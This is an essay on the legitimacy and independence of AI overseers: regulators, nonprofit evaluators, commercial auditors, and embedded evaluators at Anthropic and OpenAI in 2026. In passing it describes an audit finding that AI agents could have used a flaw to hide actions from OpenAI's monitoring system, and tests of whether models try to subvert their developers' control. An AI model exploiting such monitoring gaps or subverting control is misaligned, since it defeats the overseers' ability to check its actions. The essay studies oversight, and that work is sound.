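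Fair procedure isn't enough to make an overseer legitimate either. Estlund (2007) observes in *Democratic Authority* that a coin toss is perfectly fair, yet nobody wants to make laws that way. A regulator that approved or blocked each new model by coin toss would treat every developer alike, but it would not deserve obedience. Estlund prefers the analogy of a jury trial, where a jailer has a duty to release an acquitted defendant even if the jury was wrong, because trials are fair and also tend to reach the right verdict. If that is correct, a developer may have a duty to obey a competent regulator that mistakenly delays a harmless model.

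Under Raz's own account of legitimacy, the "service conception", an authority is normally justified if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by following their own judgement. Suppose a developer has strong reason not to endanger the public, but pressure from competitors makes it judge its own models too leniently. If it would endanger fewer people by following an evaluator's directions, the evaluator has at least the beginnings of a claim to authority. Raz's account makes no direct mention of elections or procedures, and it is the most favourable of these accounts to private evaluators.

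Buchanan and Keohane devised their standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which issue rules but have no world government or world electorate behind them. The standard requires the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution should also not persist in serious injustices, should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and should broadly do what it claims to do. It need not meet all three of these last conditions, but its claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of them.

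Outsiders usually can't check any of this directly. Buchanan and Keohane therefore put a lot of weight on whether an institution gives public reasons for its decisions and releases the information its critics need. If it persistently refuses, they presume it is illegitimate. Keohane later adapted the standard for places that lack both a strong government and a democratic public.

Private AI evaluators operate under governments, so the standard doesn't fit them exactly, but like these institutions, they have no electorate. Because the standard emphasizes information, an evaluator looks less legitimate if its contract lets the developer block publication, even if its staff want to publish. The White House's voluntary testing framework also looks less legitimate by this standard because its text was still secret in September, although the officials who run it have all the legal authority they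 need.

Overseers also have to satisfy several audiences at once. Black (2008), in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, calls these audiences "legitimacy communities" and shows that some care about legal propriety or democratic control, and others about expertise or the justice of the regulator's goals. Black examines how regulators win acceptance and what they give up for it, without trying to settle which communities are right.

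An overseer may have to make substantial concessions to win outside support. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them. It had to stop blacklisting countries that didn't comply, because neither institution would accept the practice. The body that writes international accounting standards had plenty of expertise, but the EU and the United States still demanded a new board to monitor it in the public interest before they would give their full support.

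An AI evaluator faces a similar trade-off when it signs a confidentiality agreement. The agreement reassures the developer, which might then give the evaluator access to its internal systems. But it also makes the evaluator less credible to researchers who want to check its methods and to campaigners who suspect it is hiding bad news. Because no choice satisfies every audience, an evaluator's popularity with one of them is poor evidence of its overall legitimacy.

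### The argument from expertise

Many people who favour outside evaluation think that the most expert evaluators should have a say over which models developers release. The strong version of this argument runs as follows:

1. Some models would do serious harm if their developers released them, and developers ought not to release those models.
2. The best private evaluators can identify those models more reliably than developers or officials can.
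3. Whoever can most reliably identify a wrongful release is entitled to decide whether it goes ahead.
4. Therefore, the best private evaluators are entitled to decide which releases go ahead.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second is plausible for narrow technical questions, such as whether a model can break into a particular kind of server. But a release decision also involves value judgments. Suppose a model would help hospitals diagnose rare diseases but also make criminals slightly better at hacking. Tests can estimate both effects, but they can't determine how much extra hacking is acceptable in exchange for the diagnoses. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that much of AI regulation consists of such judgments, which democracies normally leave to people who answer to citizens.

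Evaluators also work with limited information. Hadfield (2026) notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that outsiders' knowledge of frontier models comes largely from what the companies have chosen to tell them. An evaluator may be better than a developer at designing tests but worse at predicting how the model will behave, because the developer has seen far more of its behavior.

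The third premise is the weakest. Estlund calls the step from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy", and replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. If she operated on an unwilling patient, having chosen the right operation would be no defence.

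Estlund developed the point in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more influence over policy. Estlund considers the principle that whoever knows best may rule. Under that principle, Catholics would have a right to govern everyone else if Catholicism were correct. Most non-Catholics and many Catholics would reject this. Estlund concludes that expertise justifies authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken. He excludes only "crazy or vicious" views, and concedes that specifying exactly which views those are would take work.

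Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. The first reply has some force, since a majority can be badly wrong and numbers alone don't obviously entitle anyone to rule. But it doesn't rescue the third premise, because experts don't gain a good title to rule just because majorities lack one. Estlund's jury example also suggests that democracy needs more in its favour than numbers: it needs a procedure that does better than chance.

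The worry about circularity is more serious, because much depends on who counts as reasonable. But the test still gives fairly clear results for AI evaluators. Hadfield points out that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, believe AI threatens humanity's existence, which LeCun thinks is ridiculous. LeCun may be wrong, but he is neither crazy nor vicious, so an evaluator that claims authority because it understands the risk of extinction fails Estlund's test. An evaluator could well pass if it instead claims to know how often a model attacked the wrong target in a simulation, since LeCun could accept its count.

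Defenders of evaluators could weaken the third premise to say that developers ought to take expert judgement seriously. It would follow that good evaluators are entitled to a hearing, and that a developer acts badly if it ignores them. This argument seems sound, but it gives evaluators only the standing of the scientist in the restaurant and leaves the decision with the developer.

### How an expert can gain practical authority

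In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepts that experts can be bosses. He says that what makes someone a boss is a real question and sometimes has a satisfactory answer, but that the answer has to include something besides expertise. Philosophers disagree about what that is.

Peter separates three positions. The first, which almost nobody now defends, is that expertise is enough for legitimate authority. Raz takes the second, that expertise counts only in combination with other considerations, such as a need for coordination. Stephen Darwall takes the third, that expertise is the wrong kind of basis for authority, which depends instead on people's standing to hold one another accountable. His example is a financial adviser who knows exactly how you should save for retirement. You may be silly to ignore her, but you have no duty to obey her.

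Peter agrees about the adviser but thinks expertise can ground authority in some cases. Drivers have good reason to keep to the same side of the road, but no reason to prefer the left or the right until somebody picks one. An instruction to keep left therefore changes what they ought to do, unlike the adviser's instruction. Frontier developers might be in a similar position if each would be willing to delay dangerous models provided its competitors did the same. An expert body that named a common threshold could then give each developer a new reason to wait. But this works only if the others would follow, and a developer that sees no danger has no reason to coordinate.

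Peter thinks that when people reasonably contest the expertise, legitimacy has to come from accountability instead. Two people in a dispute may not know which of them is right, but they can appoint an arbitrator and hold each other to the result. The arbitrator's authority comes from their agreement. Legislatures and other agreed procedures serve the same purpose in politics.

A legislature could therefore give private evaluators the standing they lack. Britain already does this with mechanics at private garages, who carry out the yearly roadworthiness test for cars. A driver whose car fails generally can't keep using it on the road. The state picks the mechanics for their expertise, but their power to fail a car comes from the law. Hadfield and Clark propose something similar for AI. Governments would set the required outcomes, license private regulators, and require developers to buy regulatory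 services from one of them. In theory this combines the technical skill that governments lack with the democratic control that industry standards lack. Clark works at Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee, so he isn't neutral, though this is hardly a reason to reject the argument.

Developers could also give an evaluator standing by consent. If a developer signs a contract not to release a model without an evaluator's agreement, the evaluator has a real claim to the developer's obedience, because a company is free to promise not to sell something. But the contract can't give the evaluator's approval any authority over the public. A patient who consents to a risky operation accepts the risk for herself, whereas most of the people a dangerous model would harm never signed anything. Consent can therefore justify an evaluator's decision to block a release much more easily than its decision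 to approve one.

A contract is also a fragile basis for authority, because the developer can let it expire or write it so that the overseer's veto never matters. A legislature can repeal a law too, but the company can't do so on its own.

### Four overseers

The AI Office has the best formal credentials of any overseer discussed here. The directly elected European Parliament and member state governments adopted the AI Act, which gives the Commission its powers. Citizens' influence is indirect, since they don't vote for the Office's staff, but this is normal for regulators. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that giving officials broad discretion is justified only where no other kind of regulation would work, and that frontier AI is such a case.

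The doubt about the Office is whether it has enough expertise. Hadfield and Clark think that regulators in general struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and some campaigners want the EU to build more capacity to check what developers tell it. The Office could make up for much of this by relying on outside experts. Peter allows that a legitimate authority may defer to experts without being an expert itself, and the Office can consult its scientific panel of 60. If it did so and still got a decision wrong, a developer would probably have a duty to comply while appealing. If the Office habitually ignored its experts, this duty would weaken, because its procedure would no longer be much better than chance.

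California's attorney general has a more direct democratic claim because the state's voters elect him, and he has legal authority to enforce consumer law. But he arguably lacks a democratic mandate on AI testing in particular. The legislature passed SB 53, which did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and the governor had vetoed the broader SB 1047. OpenAI could argue that the state is using old laws to obtain in court what it had failed to enact.

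Legislatures write general laws partly because they can't foresee every kind of misconduct, so a ban on deceiving the public still applies when the deception concerns a new product. The attorney general must also convince a judge, who hears both sides and their expert witnesses. This procedure can make up for much of the missing expertise, as it does for a jury. It does less to address the fact that an order to change OpenAI's testing would affect people all over the world, while only Californians can vote the attorney general out.

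A nonprofit evaluator such as METR is in nearly the opposite position: it has expertise, but no electorate or legislature has chosen it. Most of its current work doesn't require that kind of mandate, just as people can rightly believe seismologists about earthquakes without having elected them. METR does need a good record and methods that others can examine. Buchanan and Keohane's standard also favours METR, since few other bodies could have produced the investigation of the Hugging Face agents that it published with Redwood Research. Such a benefit gives others a reason to support METR's work and not obstruct it, but neither that benefit nor greater expertise would give them a duty to obey METR. Before METR could block a release, a legislature or the developer would have to give it that power.

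A commercial auditor such as Accenture has the developer's consent because it works under contract. The contract gives it a right of access, but doesn't give anyone else a reason to trust it. A hospital that reads a clean report wants to know whether the auditor is competent and whether it would have reported bad news, and the contract doesn't establish either. Whether it would have reported bad news is harder to judge because the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

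Financial auditors face the same difficulty and partly solve it through licensing, public standards and the threat of punishment. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final word on its standards. They also want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit without influencing its conclusions. Legal backing of this kind could make up for an auditor's lack of public standing, but not for a lack of skill in testing models.

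In these cases, legal authority and expertise are poor substitutes for each other. An authorised body can usually gain expertise more easily than an expert body can gain authority, because hiring scientists is faster than passing a law.

### Does legitimacy make developers comply?

People's beliefs about an overseer's legitimacy may directly affect how they behave, though its normative legitimacy does not. The best-known evidence comes from Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and re-interviewed 804 of them about a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and what they thought of the police and courts. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to get caught.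 Their views of legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the authorities behaved fairly.

The study is limited because people may not admit to shoplifting on the telephone, and law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the later research in 2017 and found little evidence that fairer treatment causes people to obey the law more. Experiments have given mixed results. In Queensland, drivers thought better of police who followed a script designed to be fair and respectful during roadside breath tests. When researchers tried a similar approach in Scotland, drivers' opinions got slightly worse, possibly because of how officers reacted to the experiment. Fairness probably matters alongside the threat of penalties, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

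Applying findings about drivers to companies requires a further inference. Some research covers small businesses. Søren Winter and Peter May found that Danish farmers' compliance with environmental rules depended on their sense of duty and others' expectations, as well as the risk of inspection. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that compliance in Australian nursing homes tended to improve after inspections in which managers felt that the inspectors trusted them. On a farm or in a nursing home, though, the person who feels fairly or unfairly treated is often the person who decides whether to comply.

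At a frontier developer, by contrast, lawyers and executives make the major decisions together, with investors watching. A chief executive who admires the AI Office might still delay an expensive evaluation if a competitor were about to release a better model. Black notes that acceptance based on self-interest is less durable than acceptance based on moral conviction, and a company's acceptance is likely to involve a lot of self-interest. Companies can also complain of unfairness for tactical reasons. OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out may be sincere, but its lawyers would have reason to make it even if the company didn't believe it.

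Findings about individuals probably apply best to the developer's staff. An engineer who notices an agent behaving strangely has to decide whether to report it, and a manager has to decide how frankly to answer a regulator's question. If they see the overseer as fair and competent, they may tell it more than the company is required to disclose. This would matter most for incidents inside the company, where fines deter least because discovery is unlikely. This conjecture is reasonable, but no study of frontier developers seems to have tested it.

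### The charge of partisanship

Many of the people who can evaluate frontier models belong to, or are close to, the AI safety movement, a loose network of researchers and funders who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics say this makes their oversight partisan. The charge came up in 2024, before the US government appointed Paul Christiano to lead AI safety work at its new institute. Christiano had founded the research group from which METR emerged. VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff objected to the planned appointment because they feared his ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement closely linked to AI safety, would compromise the institute's objectivity.

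In his debate with Caplan, Estlund worried that educated voters might share some trait that skews their judgement, even after researchers have allowed for race, class and gender. He argued that nobody needs to prove that such a trait exists, because a reasonable person could suspect it. For AI evaluators, one possible trait is fear of catastrophe. People who fear catastrophe are more likely to choose a career in preventing it, so the profession may contain few people who think the danger is small. Evaluators who share this fear might design tests for deception and neglect duller problems, such as bad medical advice, and they might count every ambiguous result as alarming.

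Defenders of the evaluators can reply that caring about a danger is different from misreporting it. Most fire inspectors presumably worry about fires more than the average person does, but people don't consider them a faction. An evaluator's motives also don't show that its measurements are wrong. If it reports that a model attacked unauthorised targets in a third of simulated runs, a sceptic can examine the runs if the evaluator and the developer let her. And if safety-minded outsiders don't test a model, the people who decide whether it is safe will mostly be employees who profit from its release, and they aren't neutral either.

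This reply works well for measurements but badly for decisions about acceptable risk. *Authority and Expertise* defends a principle that helps to explain why. An expert's authority is justified only if it corrects a failing in the person who obeys, without exposing them to much the same problem again. Suppose developers are biased towards release and evaluators towards delay. Giving evaluators control of releases would replace one bias with another, and it would be unclear whether decisions had improved. Some people would still prefer the bias towards delay, because a delayed model can come out later and a catastrophe may be permanent. But that preference is itself a judgement about how much risk is worth taking, and LeCun would reject it.

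The most practical remedy is to choose evaluators who disagree. Buchanan and Keohane want outside critics whose interests and commitments don't overlap too closely with those of the institution they check, and the same principle could apply among evaluators. A sceptic of catastrophic risk could help choose the tests and write a dissent where she thinks the report exaggerates. If she and a committed safety researcher agreed on what a model had done, it would be hard to dismiss their finding as partisan. They might still disagree about whether to release the model, and a body accountable to voters should make that decision.

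## Independence of outside evaluators

A panel of evaluators with different views would reassure few people if the developer could choose its members, cut off their pay or suppress their report. An evaluator is independent to the extent that it can reach and publish conclusions the developer dislikes without losing by it. Five questions help to judge this:

1. Who selects the evaluator?
2. Who pays it?
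3. Who sets the scope of its work?
4. Who controls what it publishes?
5. Who can end the arrangement?

Suppose a man selling his house hires a surveyor to reassure buyers. He can pick one known to be lenient, and she may go easy on the house because she hopes he will hire her again. He can show her only the ground floor, so that she truthfully reports dry rooms while the roof leaks. He can remove a page from her report, or end the inspection when she asks for a ladder. She may be honest throughout, but buyers have to take that on trust.

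An evaluator can be very independent if it doesn't need the developer's permission. METR tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement, according to the list of past evaluations that appears beside its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The developers had published the weights, so METR could download the models and test them without asking. But an evaluator can learn little from a downloaded model about how the company trained it, monitored it or used it internally. To learn that, it usually has to accept some of the company's terms.

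### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides the best causal evidence on auditors' independence, from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

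The economists and the regulator ran a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the old system and changed the rules for the other 233. At those plants, the economists assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

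Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (mostly soot and dust). The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the rules changed auditors' behavior and did not just attract more honest auditors.

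The plants also reduced their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. These plants faced the greatest risk from a truthful report, because the regulator tended to reserve its severe penalties for extreme violations.

Because the researchers introduced the main changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But a simple calculation shows why they might work. Let V be the profit an auditor expects from a client's future business, and q the chance that a bad report will lose it. Let L be what the auditor would lose if someone exposed a false report, and c the chance of exposure. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest if:

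c × L ≥ q × V

Suppose an auditor expects €1 million in future profit from a client, and a bad report carries a 40% chance of losing that client. Honesty then costs the auditor €400,000 on average. If being caught lying would cost €2 million, the auditor will be honest only if the chance of being caught is at least 20%. Suppose the auditor also has a joint business with the client worth €20 million, and a bad report carries the same 40% chance of losing it. Honesty then costs €8.4 million on average, and the auditor would lie even if certain to be caught.

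Randomly assigning auditors in Gujarat made q very small, because a plant could no longer replace an auditor it disliked. Paying auditors from a central pool stopped plants from paying more for a better result, and the repeat measurements raised c.

A government could copy the payment rule for AI fairly easily by charging developers a levy and paying evaluators from the proceeds. A levy of 0.1% of revenue on a developer with $70 billion in annual revenue would raise $70 million a year, enough to employ 140 people at $500,000 each before computing costs. Repeat checks would suit some kinds of testing. A second team could rerun a sample of tests on a stored copy of the same model, with enough runs to distinguish chance variation from inaccurate reporting. Assessments of whether managers take warnings seriously would be harder to repeat.

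Random assignment would be difficult while there are so few qualified evaluators. They are also less interchangeable than firms that measure smoke, because a team that studies a model's internal workings can't easily replace one that tests its hacking skills. An official could draw lots among the teams within each speciality, but if there were only two, a developer would still have a good idea of which was coming next.

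Other features of the Gujarat scheme have no close equivalent in AI yet. Particulate pollution has a numerical limit and a standard way to measure it, but an AI model's tendency to deceive has neither. Gujarat's regulator also required the audits and could close a plant, whereas a truthful report on an AI model may not reach anyone with the power to act on it.

### Credit ratings and financial audits

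Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they assembled from home loans. A bank could get preliminary opinions from several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating, so investors never saw the rejected opinions. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, so conflicts of interest were probably not the only cause.

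Financial auditors had a similar problem at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The act also transferred the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors.

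The same law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The board can fine an audit firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Companies still pay their own auditors, so the American reform relies more on raising c and L than on removing V. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) offers some evidence that this approach works. Among foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail than those in countries that refused to let the board inspect. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because the countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways.

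### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Frontier developers began to admit embedded evaluators in 2026, though no law required it, and the terms varied widely. The case for embedding them is that danger may arise long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

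In October, Anthropic announced that it had admitted six METR employees, according to CNA. They have office space, company hardware, and access to tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models are built.

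These terms address the question about publication better than any others announced in 2026. But the exception for privileged information could cover much of the frankest analysis of a serious accident, because privileged information usually means confidential communications with lawyers, and a company's lawyers often direct the investigation. Anthropic also agreed to the arrangement voluntarily, and no regulator could force it to keep METR.

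Accenture is much less independent, because Anthropic pays it and the two companies run a joint business group. When they announced the group in December 2025, they planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. An Accenture report that damaged Anthropic's reputation would also damage a product that Accenture sells. Accenture is like the auditor with the €20 million joint business, where the audit fee hardly matters.

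Accenture has a reputation to protect with thousands of other clients, so it may have a lot to lose if it is found to be lenient. But this deters leniency only if someone else can discover it, and few outsiders will ever see what Accenture sees inside Anthropic.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI agreed on different terms with each group. The table compares the main ones with METR's terms at Anthropic.

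| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with access close to that of internal risk teams | Customer data, privileged information and some details of model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, for agreed models and periods | Confidential information; employees' statements that OpenAI has not confirmed and Apollo cannot verify |
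| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Non-public information; all results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Confidential information |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A developer has good reason to vet people who will see its most valuable secrets, and Reuters has reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking information to rivals. But OpenAI could also use a security review to keep out a persistent critic, and outsiders would struggle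 to tell whether it had. Requiring OpenAI to give a neutral third party written reasons for any rejection would reduce this risk without exposing any secrets.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months testing four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. OpenAI agreed to supply relevant code, training results and intermediate versions of its models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information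 is unfavourable.

That last promise is useful but hard to check, because if OpenAI withholds a file on security grounds, Apollo can't read it to see whether it would also embarrass the company.

METR has more freedom within a narrow area. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can set its own priorities and decide which experiments to run, but only for the chosen training run and within agreed access. OpenAI had described its earlier outside testing as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods to a particular capability. Freedom to choose methods is valuable, but it doesn't expand what an evaluator can inspect.

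Transluce's terms are the clearest about what happens when the evaluator wants more access. Its staff can ask for it and OpenAI decides, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce can therefore bypass the managers whose work it is assessing, but it still has to appeal within OpenAI.

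### What employees may tell an evaluator

To understand a company, an evaluator has to talk to its staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

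Apollo, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says it can publish what it learns in these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence such as the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

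The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer can be mistaken and lunchtime gossip is poor evidence. But to get an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. If only three people knew about the weekend, OpenAI could easily guess who had talked. An engineer who expected this might not mention the monitor, and Apollo would have no refusal to disclose.

### The promise of employee-like access

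In response to a similar commitment by Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Since Transluce accepted the terms and hopes to continue working with OpenAI, it had little reason to make them sound worse than they are.

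Sydney Von Arx, a critic outside the pilot who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, went further. She told public radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. She also said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Access to Slack and to staff is a good test of the promise, because an employee without Slack or permission to talk to most colleagues would find it hard to do an ordinary job.

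Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of the investigation and could set different terms for each group. The magazine also found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had said evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

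Mowshowitz was more favourable. He welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI ran the pilots without being forced to, but thought the pilots plainly fell short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the September pledge. The Accord calls for independent assessment but not employee-like access, so a company could meet the weaker commitment while breaking the stronger one.

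OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may well be true, but it would still fall short of what Altman promised. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start cautiously, but Altman knew about it when he made the pledge, and Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier without waiting for standards.

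Apollo's position is awkward because its own publications set a higher standard. In September, it argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), published a day later, warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. In November, Apollo accepted less and called the pilot an ambitious first step.

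By early December, Apollo seemed less satisfied. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". The story doesn't specify where Meinke made the remark or include a reply to it from OpenAI. If he is right, Apollo may be unable to settle some of its four claims. A search of one part of training could find subversion, but finding none there would be little evidence that the rest was free of it.

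Accepting imperfect terms can still be reasonable. If Apollo had refused, OpenAI might have hired a more pliable group, and the public would have learned less. But when an evaluator accepts, the developer can then point to its involvement as proof of openness. Apollo's right to describe its limits publicly therefore matters a good deal, as long as readers hear about those limits as well as the conclusions.

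### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also dismissed three safety employees, which raised further doubts about its commitment to embedded evaluators. The three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise, according to Boise State Public Radio. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's pledge had been an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

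The radio report doesn't give OpenAI's reason for the dismissals or quote any of the three as claiming that they lost their jobs for helping evaluators. Korbak's role makes the suspicion understandable, but OpenAI may have had other reasons, and former employees may have grievances of their own. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, though somewhat better evidence of the likely effect on evaluators. Employees who see the evaluators' main contact lose his job may become more careful about what they tell evaluators, even if his dismissal had nothing to do with that role.

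### Money, access and conflicts of interest

The evaluators' open letter proposed a rule against evaluators having other significant business with the developer, which Accenture clearly breaks. The rule would also keep large consulting firms out of a market that smaller specialist groups would like to lead, so the signatories had an interest in proposing it. That doesn't make it a bad rule, and Congress adopted a similar one after Enron.

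Goodfire is harder to classify. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, according to OpenAI, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing so much suggests that Goodfire's owners care about more than money. But as long as a sale remains possible, they could lose a lot of money by offending OpenAI, the most likely buyer.

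Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have given it free access to their models. METR relies on donations and has named the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme housed at the conference organization TED, as the source of its largest funding. Relying on donations helps protect METR from developers' commercial interests, but it protects less well against accusations of partisanship, because donors can have strong views too.

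Refusing a fee doesn't reduce V to zero either. An evaluator of closed models needs access as much as a commercial auditor needs clients, because without it the evaluator has little to study and little to show its donors. Transluce's six weeks inside OpenAI start in early December, and the two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 on terms they haven't settled. Transluce will therefore probably finish its report at about the time it negotiates its next visit. It is free to write what it thinks, but OpenAI can punish a harsh report by offering worse terms.

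This makes the length of an arrangement important. A developer that wants to expel an evaluator halfway through a two-year contract has to explain why, but it can let a six-week contract expire without explanation.

### What embedded evaluators have published

At least one embedded evaluation had produced public findings by December. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had deep access to code, documents and some technical staff. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide many of their actions from the monitoring system.

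OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, and said the findings had helped it strengthen those safeguards. The groups had not checked the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system during the review, so it might have found some of the flaws without the groups' help. There is still good reason to think the evaluators influenced OpenAI, because they appear to have told it about specific weaknesses it had missed.

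OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups could not independently disclose where it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed minor details or serious findings.

OpenAI has given outside evaluators more independence without a legal order to do so. Before METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, as METR disclosed at the top. Under the November agreements, Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo also says OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

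Transluce's agreement lets it study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but bars it from publishing any results about such models. This ban is hard to defend. The most capable model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype, so the ban covers the kind of model that outsiders most need to know about. OpenAI can reasonably want to hide a new model's capabilities from competitors, but it could have allowed Transluce to publish safety findings without describing what the model can do.

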